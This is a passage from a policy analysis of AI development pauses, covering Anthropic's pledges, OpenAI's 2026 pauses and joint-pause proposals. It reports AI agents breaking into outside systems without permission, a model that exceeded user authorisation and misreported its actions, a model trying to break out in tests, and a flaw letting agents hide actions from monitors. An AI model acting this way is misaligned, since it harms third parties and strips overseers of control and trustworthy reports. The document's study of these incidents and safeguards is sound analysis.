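Anthropic replies, in part, that the old signal was never very clear. Its models already pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but Anthropic says this isn't strong evidence that the risk is high, and a longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive. A pause based on such evidence might not have persuaded anyone else. The company now publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it promises to admit when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the model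 adds little to the risk from rivals' models. Because Anthropic can now admit to a danger without having to stop, it no longer has the old incentive to keep quiet.

That is more honest, if Anthropic keeps to it. But a written warning from a company that continues anyway is less convincing than a pause that costs it money.

A pledge that depends on what rivals do can also reward them for being careful, which an unconditional pledge can't. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors resembles the copying strategies in Fernández Domingos and Han's simulations, but one careless company cancels the reward for all the others.

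Much of the disagreement is about how much influence a careful company loses by falling behind. Amodei believes in a "race to the top", in which Anthropic's good practices spread because they attract researchers and customers whom its competitors also want. He thinks this works best for the company in the lead, but admits that it still works to some extent for others, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's strategy encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, which is a bad trade if even the best safety practices are inadequate. Amodei's admission that the strategy still works to some extent for companies behind the leader weakens the case against stopping first. A company that drops from first to a close second would keep some of its influence, though one that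 fell years behind might lose nearly all of it.

### Who decides how big the lead is?

Anthropic decides for itself whether it has a significant lead. It admits in the policy that it will often lack the information to know which commitment applies and will have to use its best judgement. Rodriguez objects more broadly that each company sets its own limits, evaluates its own models, and can change the limits whenever it likes.

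The company also has a financial reason to decide that its lead is small, since it can then carry on and earn more, while overestimating its lead could make it stop and lose its place. Tech Trenches notes that before Anthropic's shares started trading in November, the company warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Even an honest company could lean towards the answer that lets it continue, because rivals' unreleased models always give it some reason to doubt its lead.

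Anthropic has put some checks on this. If it thinks AI systems like its own pose a high risk, and justifies continuing partly by comparing itself with rivals, it must publish what it knows about those rivals' capabilities and precautions. If the comparison is a major part of the decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's mission, must both approve the risk report. Outside experts must also review the report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information.

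These checks make it harder for Anthropic to falsely claim that a rival is close, but they don't give the reviewers access to the rival's models. The reviewers can check whether Anthropic's reasoning is sound and whether its own model is as dangerous as it says, but they would mostly have to judge the size of the lead from the same public releases and rumours as Anthropic.

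## OpenAI's training pauses of August to October 2026

Between July and October 2026 OpenAI stopped several parts of its research for days or weeks at a time, and then cancelled the release of a new model. Its AI agents had repeatedly got into other organisations' systems without permission, most seriously in a July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, its next flagship model, might be good enough at hacking to count as Critical under its Preparedness Framework. These pauses are the closest so far to a test of the objection that pausing lets rivals catch up, because a leading developer halted some of its training while its competitors were free to carry on.

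### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI's first pause came immediately after the July attack. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI says it paused inference (running trained models rather than training them) in its research clusters wherever a model could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed its other work piece by piece to decide what could restart.

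In the best-known pause, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release, including some of Astra's training. OpenAI hasn't given the exact dates, but the pause seems to have been over by the time the company announced it on 18 August.

OpenAI had already said on 7 August that it was slowing work on Astra because of the model's hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models for that reason.

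OpenAI held its largest planned reinforcement learning run, meant for future versions of Astra, for longer and restarted it on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. The company called the run "planned" in one post and "restarted" in the next, so it isn't clear whether the run had begun before the hold. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

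OpenAI continued smaller training runs and tests, other research, and work on products for customers, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Many jobs involving Astra had to wait until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems, and it moved safety and alignment work first. OpenAI announced no break in pretraining, so it could presumably keep preparing the base models for later generations.

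The September pause was wider, covering the training, evaluation and tool use of OpenAI's most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and "internal inference" on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The pause therefore began on 20 September. Customers apparently kept their access, since the only inference OpenAI mentions is internal.

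| Dates | What stopped | What went on |
|---|---|---|
| From July, straight after the attack | Running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use the internet | Research that needed neither; the rest restarted case by case |
| Two weeks, before 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | Pretraining and customer products, as far as OpenAI has said |
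| Until 28 August | The largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Smaller training runs and tests, other research, customer products |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and use with tools of the most capable models | Customers' use of released models, apparently |
| Announced at the end of September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Plans for further training from the same base model |

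### The model OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved in internal tests. Zvi notes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the company told the Wall Street Journal Astra was not one of the models whose training it had paused. According to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Saachi Jain, who runs safety systems at OpenAI, said the model was less lazy than its predecessor but didn't reliably stay within what users had authorised and didn't always tell them accurately what it had done.

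Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the cancellation as a normal part of business. OpenAI hopes to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning and use it for later versions of GPT-6, so most of what it spent on pretraining should not be wasted.

A developer that cancels a release loses customers and a place in the public rankings, but it keeps its research. OpenAI still had whatever it learned from building GPT-6.1 Astra, but it probably couldn't use the model as freely as a reliable one, because a model that misreports its own actions makes a poor research assistant.

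The worry about rebounds is that a developer will hurry after a pause and take less care. The dates could fit that pattern, because OpenAI restarted its big run on 28 August and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but OpenAI hasn't said which run produced the model. The company also caught the problem and gave up the launch, which a developer in a hurry would not be expected to do.

### How much progress the pauses cost

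OpenAI says its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it doesn't say how long the delays were. The pauses of two weeks in the summer and 11 days in September add up to 25 days, or about 0.8 months. The company would have lost that much time only if it had made no progress on those days, but much of its research continued.

At the ratio Lifland found for Anthropic's pretraining delay, OpenAI would lose only about a day and a half of progress from a 25-day delay. That estimate is probably too low, because the September stop also kept OpenAI's researchers from using their best models. In Lifland's model, each day of delay to internal use sets progress back far more than a day of delay to pretraining.

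The pessimistic assumption is that the hold on the largest run stopped all progress. The attack was in July and the run restarted on 28 August, so the hold lasted less than two months. Rounding that up to two months and adding the 11 days in September gives 2.4 months.

The L − kP rule turns these losses into leads. This table assumes that rivals keep to their full normal speed (k = 1):

| Progress OpenAI lost | Lead left over a rival 1 month behind | Lead left over a rival 7 months behind |
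|---|---|---|
| 0.05 months, at Lifland's ratio | 0.95 months | 6.95 months |
| 0.8 months, counting every day of the two pauses | 0.2 months | 6.2 months |
| 2.4 months, counting the hold as a full stop | −1.4 months | 4.6 months |

A company just behind OpenAI could have caught up with or passed it, but one seven months behind would still have been more than four months behind, even on the pessimistic figure.

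OpenAI's new monitoring may set the company back as much as both pauses did. OpenAI now runs automatic checks on its models' reasoning and actions, and estimates that these add about 20% to the computing power used by the inference they cover. If the same were true of all its computing, OpenAI would get a sixth less work out of its chips. At 3.25 months of progress for each doubling of compute, that would be a delay of 26 days. The real delay must be shorter because the checks don't cover everything, but they do cover a lot, since reinforcement learning consists largely of running the model repeatedly.

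eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* calls this a "hidden operational tax". Unlike the pauses, it has no end date. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI also says that its new safety reviews slow the pace of releases.

Experts told Fortune in early August that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. That estimate leaves out the engineers' time and any training that OpenAI put off.

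OpenAI describes the pause in training and evaluation as a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary on the site ai-today.org. The company wants other developers to accept the same limits, which gives it a reason to stress what it gave up. It has also decided to publish how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has changed over time. This should help outsiders follow its pretraining, but it would probably show little about a pause in reinforcement learning, which isn't aimed at predicting text.

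### The close rivals

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It had trained the model on more than 100,000 chips, in its largest run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Greg Brockman, the company's president, called the model a "generational leap".

By the end of the month Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5, and Zvi thought the company had "a clear edge right now at the high end". Anthropic launched another model, Sonnet 5.5, on the day OpenAI's cancellation became public, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* points out.

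Zvi's view is one commentator's judgement, but later scores are consistent with it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index in late 2026, and models from OpenAI, Google and Meta ranked between it and the best Chinese model. Google and Meta were therefore close enough to gain from any weeks that OpenAI lost, though one set of scores can't show whether they did.

The pauses probably didn't put Anthropic ahead. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 within about ten days of the start of the September pause, so it must have done nearly all the work on the model before then. The summer pause is a more plausible cause, since OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release. But OpenAI had never announced a release date for Astra, so outsiders can't tell how late the model was.

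OpenAI lost its next chance to move ahead, in October, because GPT-6.1 Astra did badly in safety tests. Even without these setbacks, Anthropic might well have taken the lead in September. The leading American companies are so close that a single release can change which one is first.

If the pauses helped Anthropic, they helped a company whose chief executive had just called for the whole industry to slow down. The objection to pausing is mainly that it could hand the lead to a careless developer. Losing the lead to another fairly careful company does much less harm to safety, though it may still discourage the first company from pausing again.

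Zvi suggested that Anthropic reciprocate by releasing nothing at the level of Opus or Mythos until the end of the year, unless OpenAI released its next upgrade or someone else plausibly caught up with Opus 5.5. This would have been a surgical pause applied to releases.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 before the end of the year, though it also began its six-week pretraining delay and its trial of 14-day waits in November. OpenAI's example may have made these steps easier, but Anthropic has not linked the pretraining delay to OpenAI's pauses.

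Rivals that wanted to pause in response would have struggled to do so, because they learned about OpenAI's pauses late. OpenAI announced the two-week pause when it was apparently over. It resumed training on 1 October but disclosed this only on 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. For those three weeks, a competitor relying on public statements would have thought that OpenAI had still not resumed training. Fudenberg and Koh's models suggest that such delays make joint restraint harder.

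When OpenAI announced the two-week pause, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of an "incredible feeling of urgency", partly to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). He seems to have assumed that other developers wouldn't wait and would soon have models as dangerous as Astra.

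### The developers months behind

A pause by OpenAI alone shouldn't shrink the American lead over China if another American company is level with it or ahead, because that company keeps advancing the frontier. The L − kP rule gives the loss of OpenAI's own lead, which was at most a few weeks unless the hold on the largest run set the company back much more than it seems to have.

Measurements of how far rivals lag are too coarse to detect a change as small as the pauses might have caused. In July, two indexes' estimates of the lag for Moonshot's Kimi K3 differed by three and a half months, more than four times the 0.8 months that OpenAI lost if every day of the two pauses was wasted. The average Chinese lag of seven months on the Epoch Capabilities Index comes from several years of data, so a few lost weeks would hardly move it.

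The limited evidence suggests that the gap didn't shrink. Estimates made between the summer and November mostly put the best Chinese or open-weight models three to seven months behind, and by November Tom's Hardware was reporting that the gap might grow. The estimates come from different tests, so the differences between them don't show a trend.

Scores on the Artificial Analysis index also don't settle whether the pauses let rivals catch up. The index added new tests, so comparing summer scores with November scores would exaggerate how much ground Chinese models lost. The 18-point gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro comes from one version of the index, but it only shows where the two models stood after the pauses.

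A wider gap in November wouldn't prove that pauses are harmless, because Chinese developers were also losing access to rented American chips, and Anthropic and OpenAI were making their models harder to distil. If OpenAI's pauses helped Chinese developers slightly while these restrictions hurt them a lot, the public scores would look much as they do.

The cancelled release might even have slowed followers, because they had one fewer new model to copy. The effect was probably small, since they could still learn from GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's new models.

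It may also be too early to see all the pauses' effects. Astra came out soon after the summer pause, but OpenAI had done much of the work on it earlier. The run that OpenAI held back until 28 August was for later versions, so any delay to them would show up in releases months afterwards. If OpenAI's models in early 2027 are late, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the cause was the pause, the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra or the slower safety reviews.

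### Did the pauses bring in new developers?

No developer is known to have entered the race or raised money because OpenAI stopped. This is very weak evidence against entry after a long halt, since pauses of two weeks and 11 days were too short to attract entrants. An investor who heard about the first pause on 18 August had ten days before even the largest run restarted, which is too little time to fund a new developer.

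A new company would also take a long time to become visible. xAI took 19 months to get from its launch to Grok-3, so a company founded in August 2026 that grew as fast would reach a comparable point in March 2028. It would need a very large number of chips, given that OpenAI used more than 100,000 for Astra.

OpenAI's researchers could have responded to the pauses faster than investors. A researcher tired of waiting for permission to run experiments could have joined a competitor within weeks, raising the competitor's k without adding a player. A founder or recruit who named the pauses as the reason for leaving would be better evidence of their effect than any count of developers. A departure alone wouldn't show much, because people leave OpenAI for many reasons, including worries that it is moving too fast.

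The new safeguards could make entry harder in the long run. When OpenAI's systems flag a serious problem, it alerts its safety, security and research teams and expects them to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A small developer would find it much harder than a large one to keep that many specialists on call. The 20% overhead of monitoring, by contrast, weighs about equally on large and small developers because it grows with the amount of computing.

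No rule currently requires other companies to copy these safeguards. A newcomer that ignored them would get about a fifth more work out of the same chips than one that monitored everything as OpenAI does. The safeguards therefore keep out careless newcomers only if regulators, customers or investors insist on them.

### What OpenAI did with the time

Much of the work during the pauses was security engineering. OpenAI isolated risky work more thoroughly from the internet and from its other systems. It also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it compares Astra with. Before the July attack, it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous.

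During the September stop, teams of AI agents tried to break out of the restricted systems. They found previously unknown weaknesses, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training. The company says it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit without its monitors noticing. This does not rule out a route that was difficult to exploit, or an easy one that the monitors would have noticed.

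A short pause suits repairs like these. The faults were in OpenAI's own systems, its engineers could fix them in days or weeks, and training powerful models before then would have risked another incident. Competitors also benefited somewhat, because OpenAI reported flaws in open-source software to the software's maintainers. Even on the pessimistic assumption that every paused day was wasted, the repairs set OpenAI back 0.8 months, which seems well worth it.

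The evidence that OpenAI's models became better behaved is more mixed. The company built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the July attack, to see whether models would try to break into surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of the tests and Astra never did. But OpenAI designed the test around an incident it already knew about, so Astra might do worse in a situation nobody had anticipated.

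The pause can explain little of Astra's improvement. OpenAI attributes it to several long-running projects, some of which changed pretraining, so much of the work must have come before the summer. The two weeks gave OpenAI time to rebuild parts of a computer network, but not to learn how to make each new model at least as honest as the last. The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was more deceptive than Astra in internal tests, according to the Wall Street Journal.

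Outsiders have had some chance to check OpenAI's account. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

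## Joint pauses under a shared limit and the developers who reach it

While OpenAI paused, its competitors could keep training. In a joint pause they would stop too, so nobody could use the time to get ahead. The simplest way to arrange a joint pause is a shared limit on what models can do or on how much compute a developer may use to train one. But the limit stops only the developers that have reached it, while the others keep improving.

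Suppose again that developers A to E are 0, 2, 4, 7 and 10 months behind the frontier, and that all of them obey a limit set at A's present level. A stops immediately. If the followers keep their normal speed (k = 1), B reaches the limit after two months and E after ten. The table counts the developers within one month of the limit at that speed and at half of it (k = 0.5), which assumes the followers slow down because A has nothing new for them to copy.

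| Months since the limit began | Developers within a month of it, k = 1 | Developers within a month of it, k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 12 | 5 | 4 |
| 24 | 5 | 5 |

Nobody overtakes A, so in the L − kP rule A's lead can fall to zero but no further. This is a big advantage over a unilateral pause, but it has a drawback, since developers that used to be months apart end up level.

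Other kinds of joint pause would preserve the gaps between developers. If all five stopped where they were, A would still be two months ahead of B when they restarted. The gaps would also stay the same if all five slowed to the same speed. But followers have less reason to agree to such terms. D, for example, would have to stay seven months behind for as long as the agreement lasted. Japan accepted similar terms in 1922, but it would probably have lost an open race. Chinese AI developers have roughly kept pace with American ones since 2023, so they would be giving up more.

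Having several developers at the limit may do little harm while the limit holds, provided it is well below the level at which models become dangerous, but it becomes a danger when the limit ends. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, a leader is only as careful as its lead allows, and teams that are level take no precautions. A's two-month lead allowed it some caution, but a year later it would have four rivals with equally good models. Extending the limit would also require the consent of five strong developers instead of two or three. Fudenberg and Koh's model gives more reason for hope, because level firms can hold back together if each soon finds out what the other is doing, but it has only two firms.

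### Why reaching the limit gets cheaper

As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given level of capability. One estimate is that the compute needed falls by about a factor of three a year. Another, with wide uncertainty, is about a factor of six. Estimates of catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls, range from a factor of 16 to 60 a year. Catch-up can be faster because followers can learn from the leaders' work and skip the experiments that failed.

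Catch-up is what followers do under a shared limit, so the higher rates may be the relevant ones. But they can hardly last. At 60 times a year, matching a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost less than $300,000 after two years. The lower rates already make a large difference:

| | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching today's $1 billion model, if methods improve 3 times a year | $1 billion | $333 million | $111 million |
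| Matching today's $1 billion model, if methods improve 6 times a year | $1 billion | $167 million | $28 million |
| The largest new training run without a limit, if spending triples each year | $1 billion | $3 billion | $9 billion |

The last row uses Epoch AI's finding that companies have been tripling their spending on their largest computing clusters each year. A limit matters to newcomers, even though it doesn't cause the fall in cost, because it changes what their money buys. In two years' time, $111 million would buy a frontier model under a limit, but without one it would buy a model two years out of date, while the leaders were spending $9 billion.

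Better methods lower the cost of reaching the limit, and so does training data, which ChinaTalk points out gets cheaper with time. Newcomers can also start from a model that someone else gives away. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, cites a Fortune report that Chinese open models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face last year. If the best open model is a few months behind the limit, a newcomer only has to pay for those few months of progress.

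A new developer has to pay for experiments, data and researchers as well as the final training run. Experiments get cheaper as training does, but good researchers don't. A company's first large run may well fail.

### What could keep newcomers out

The calculation assumes that methods improve as fast during a pause as before it, but the leaders do much of the research that improves them. If a joint pause halved the pace of improvement, two years would bring only as much progress as one year does now. Matching the $1 billion model after two years would then cost $333 million at the lower of the two rates and $167 million at the higher. Nobody knows how much the pace would fall, but researchers could still test many ideas on small models, and developers waiting at the limit would have a strong reason to look for savings.

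Chips are the other obstacle. Kumari reports a White House estimate that the United States has 74% of the world's compute, and Parrack puts the American advantage over China at about nine to one. The advantage is smaller between individual companies, at about 3.5 to one for a leading American developer over its Chinese counterpart.

Under a fixed limit, a shortage of chips delays a follower but doesn't stop it from reaching the limit. Suppose a Chinese developer has 3.5 times less compute than an American one, equally good methods, and no way to get more chips. It can match the American company's last model after about 14 months if methods improve threefold a year, or about eight months if they improve sixfold. A newcomer with no chips would find it harder to reach the limit, though a joint pause might help it, because developers at the limit would need fewer chips for training and could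 rent some out.

Investors may see little point in funding a model that several companies already sell and nobody is allowed to improve. Competition would push down prices, which should discourage some entrants. Lower prices would also leave the existing developers with less money for safety work. Other companies might enter anyway to be ready when the limit ended, and a government might pay for a national model even if it made no profit.

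### Stopping when a model fails a test

The oldest of four detailed or prominent proposals comes from GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, which published it six months after the 2023 open letter. Instead of a pause on a fixed date, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, propose one that starts whenever a model turns out to be dangerous. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to make biological weapons.
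2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones. It also restricts access to similar models already on sale and stops publishing related research.
3. Other developers are told, and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer of the failed model isolates it, protects it against theft, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work restarts when the models reach a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the test that caused the pause.

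Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to run the scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with penalties, hire the same auditor and follow its decisions, or obey a law. They think a shared auditor is especially promising because it would work better than voluntary pausing and be easier to arrange than a law. An agreement between competitors to stop work could also break American or European antitrust law, and a shared auditor might avoid that problem. In a survey they cite, 93% of 51 experts agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The experts weren't committing to pause, though, and Alaga and Schuett doubt that developers would sign a binding contract.

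The scheme covers followers only if they have frontier models, which Alaga and Schuett define as roughly those close to or above the average of the most capable ones. A developer further back could keep improving its model until it was capable enough to fail the tests. Even a frontier developer could continue with any model that didn't count as similar to the one that failed, and Alaga and Schuett leave the meaning of "similar" open.

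This could give followers a reason to abuse the scheme. Alaga and Schuett warn that if developers use different auditors, a lagging developer might want to trigger a pause so that it can catch up. It would gain only if the pause didn't cover its other models or if it could restart sooner, so its incentive depends heavily on the definition of "similar" and the rule for restarting.

The halt to publishing related research would hinder new entrants by slowing the spread of cheaper methods. Alaga and Schuett are less sure that developers should stop the research itself. They also want developers to keep frontier models closed, because nobody can withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. Chinese developers have done well by giving their models away, so they would have to change their business to take part.

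### Slowing automated research

The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* is the employees' petition that Axios reported on. Fist and Khan, who work at the Institute for Progress, say it has more than 1,300 signatories, from every American frontier company. The letter asks the government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It doesn't propose a pause, and it leaves the decision to use the tools for later.

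The official accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic posted messages of support, perhaps because the request commits nobody to slowing down yet. The word "international" suggests that Chinese developers would have to be involved, but the request leaves open whether followers would stop where they were or could catch up first. Restricting automated research would at first affect the leaders most, because their models are the best at it.

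The Institute for Progress has turned the idea into a two-stage plan. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose that the government first specify thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to create severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research. The company could use those resources to make further automation safer or to help more people benefit from existing AI.

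Fist and colleagues aren't sure that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the costs, so they focus on preparations that would do little harm if the danger proved small. These are mostly better information for the government, research on verification, and diplomacy. The FRONTIER Act, a bill they discuss, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and to regularly send the Commerce Department summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These reports could help officials see when a company is approaching a threshold.

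A company that crossed the threshold would still have useful work to do and products to sell, so it would lose less by complying than in a full pause. But followers below the threshold could continue automating their research until they reached it too. Fist and colleagues want policies that don't put careful companies and countries at a disadvantage, and would extend the American lead over China to gain time. This would hold back Chinese followers, but not American companies a few months behind the leader.

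Fist and colleagues also want companies to publish more about the science of AI progress, whereas Alaga and Schuett would have developers publish less during a pause. Publishing more could help rivals catch up, but Fist and colleagues reply that most frontier companies in both countries probably know the general technical facts already, and they would let companies keep important breakthroughs secret. This is a reasonable answer for established rivals but less convincing for newcomers, which know less and so would learn more.

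### Amodei's three steps

Amodei proposed in September 2026 that the industry slow down without halting training. Each frontier company would first give outside evaluators the same sort of access its employees have, so they could check its training as well as its finished models. He compares these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of "unchecked" progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The steps don't have to happen strictly in this order.

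Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and OpenAI promised to match it. According to Amodei's second essay, evaluators have since started work at Anthropic, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with leading companies, recommends similar measures. But Zvi says the companies aren't providing all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

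The second step needs government help because some of the agreements would be legally difficult. But Amodei doesn't want companies to wait for new laws. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him saying they "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" in the meantime.

The second step would not cover the Chinese developers trailing the leaders, so Amodei accepts that the size of the American lead limits how much the democracies can slow down. He would hold them back with controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against smuggling and remote access to data centres, and better protection against theft. Kumari reports that Amodei thinks these measures could widen the lead over the next three to five years.

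How long the lead lasts depends heavily on the controls. If the Americans are seven months ahead and slow to half speed while Chinese developers stay at full speed, the lead lasts 14 months. If the controls slow Chinese developers to three quarters of their normal speed, it lasts 28 months. If the controls slow them to half speed, both sides move at the same speed and the lead lasts as long as the controls work.

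The third step covers increasingly ambitious agreements. Governments could ban certain dangerous uses, test models for acute risks, set up a global standards body, or limit how fast AI improves itself. Amodei thinks a broad agreement to slow AI development would be much harder, because the reward for cheating could be enormous. He would accept only agreements that governments can verify well, or that are narrow enough that cheating wouldn't bring a decisive military advantage.

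Zvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone who matters, and suspects that he wouldn't. His answer would help show why he opposes a pause. If his main objection is that China would get ahead, a verified joint pause removes it. But if he mainly wants the benefits of AI soon and believes that companies can build it safely, he has as much reason to oppose a joint pause as a unilateral one.

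### What a joint pause needs

To avoid adding players near the frontier, a joint pause has to include followers before they get there. Covering only the current leaders is easier because there are few of them, but it leaves everyone else free to catch up. Followers would probably agree to join only if they were allowed to close at least some of the gap. A compromise might let them improve at a limited speed, which would delay their arrival at the frontier and give the leaders more time for safety work.

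Regulators would also have to tighten a limit on training compute as methods improve. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ operations. If methods improve threefold a year, a model trained within the limit two years later would be as good as one trained today with nine times as much compute, so the limit would slow the leaders rather than pause them. To hold capability steady, regulators would have to cut the limit to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations after two years, or to 2.8 × 10²⁴ if methods improved sixfold a year. Twelve developers had trained models with at least 10²⁵ operations by June 2025, so regulators would soon have many more companies to watch.

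A limit on capability doesn't need this adjustment, because it applies however efficiently a developer trains its model. But a developer may not learn that a model is over the limit until after training it. Regulators could combine the two, using a compute limit to decide which training runs need permission and testing models during training to decide when to stop.

The developers also have to protect the models they already have, because anyone who stole one could reach the limit without paying for training. Parrack counts the time to improve security as a benefit of slowing down. Alaga and Schuett think that protecting a dangerous model might eventually require military-grade security. Security doesn't help once a model's weights are public, so a joint pause would also need a rule about releasing open models near the limit.

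Verification gets harder as training requires fewer chips. OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips to train GPT-6 Astra. If training efficiency triples each year, a run of the same length could produce an equally capable model with about 11,000 chips after two years. If it improves sixfold each year, the run would need about 2,800. The four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in 2025 rented about 300 servers, or about 2,400 chips at the usual eight per server. Evaluators inside the known companies wouldn't find a project like that, so inspectors would also need to know where the chips were and who was renting them.

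Finally, the developers need to agree in advance on how to restart. Alaga and Schuett expect that, without a rule, other developers would want to resume before the one whose model failed. If A is two months ahead of B, and A needs six months to fix its model while B needs only two, B restarts four months earlier and ends up two months ahead. A company that foresees this has a reason not to look too hard for dangerous capabilities. An auditor or regulator could avoid the problem by deciding when everyone restarts, though B would then have to wait for A to fix its model.

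If many developers are equally advanced when the pause ends, lifting the limit all at once would start the race that the pause was meant to avoid. Raising it in small steps, with tests at each one, would give them less to gain from racing. OpenAI's proposal that developers prove their safeguards before each new level of capability could work this way if it applied to all developers, including newcomers.

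None of the four proposals meets all these conditions. Alaga and Schuett's scheme has the clearest rule for restarting but leaves out weaker followers. Amodei's has evaluators inside the companies and measures to hold China back, but it relies on China's agreement, which he doesn't expect to be easy to get. The Institute for Progress would develop verification technology before anyone needs it. That seems sensible whether or not one supports a pause, since nobody could build it quickly in an emergency.

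### The American, Chinese and industry positions

The Trump administration and House Speaker Mike Johnson oppose a general slowdown for fear of losing to China. Johnson thinks AI companies can regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the companies should be accountable for what they create.

The companies' leaders are more willing to slow down, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. Sam Altman agreed with Amodei that the industry needs to pace frontier development. Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thinks research is unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back what they develop, which would only delay releases.

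*Global Times*, a Chinese state-run newspaper, presented the American argument as a dispute between two groups that both want to contain China. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, quotes Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, as saying that when staying ahead gets harder, "you want everyone else to slow down". Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments haven't given them an overwhelming lead.

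Amodei's essays partly support the suspicion. He calls for tighter chip controls alongside a slowdown, and he wants any agreement to preserve the American lead. A Chinese official could reasonably read this as asking China to stay behind. But Ma also predicted that no company would really slow down, even though OpenAI had already paused some of its training by then. Amodei also fears self-improving AI regardless of who builds it.

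The experts in *Global Times* don't reject cooperation. Zhou Mi, of the Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation, says that no country can handle AI's problems alone and that the major economies need to coordinate. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to the American debate by criticising "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and calling for open development that benefits everyone. Neither man says whether China would accept a limit. The emphasis on openness is hard to reconcile with a pause that keeps models closed and restricts chips, so China might ask for an end to some export controls in return for joining, but Amodei relies on those controls to make a slowdown safe.

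### The US–China dialogue

The US and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described "candid, in-depth and constructive" exchanges during trade consultations in September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that a few days later, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold what the White House calls a Super Intelligence Dialogue, with a meeting due by November. They also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents.

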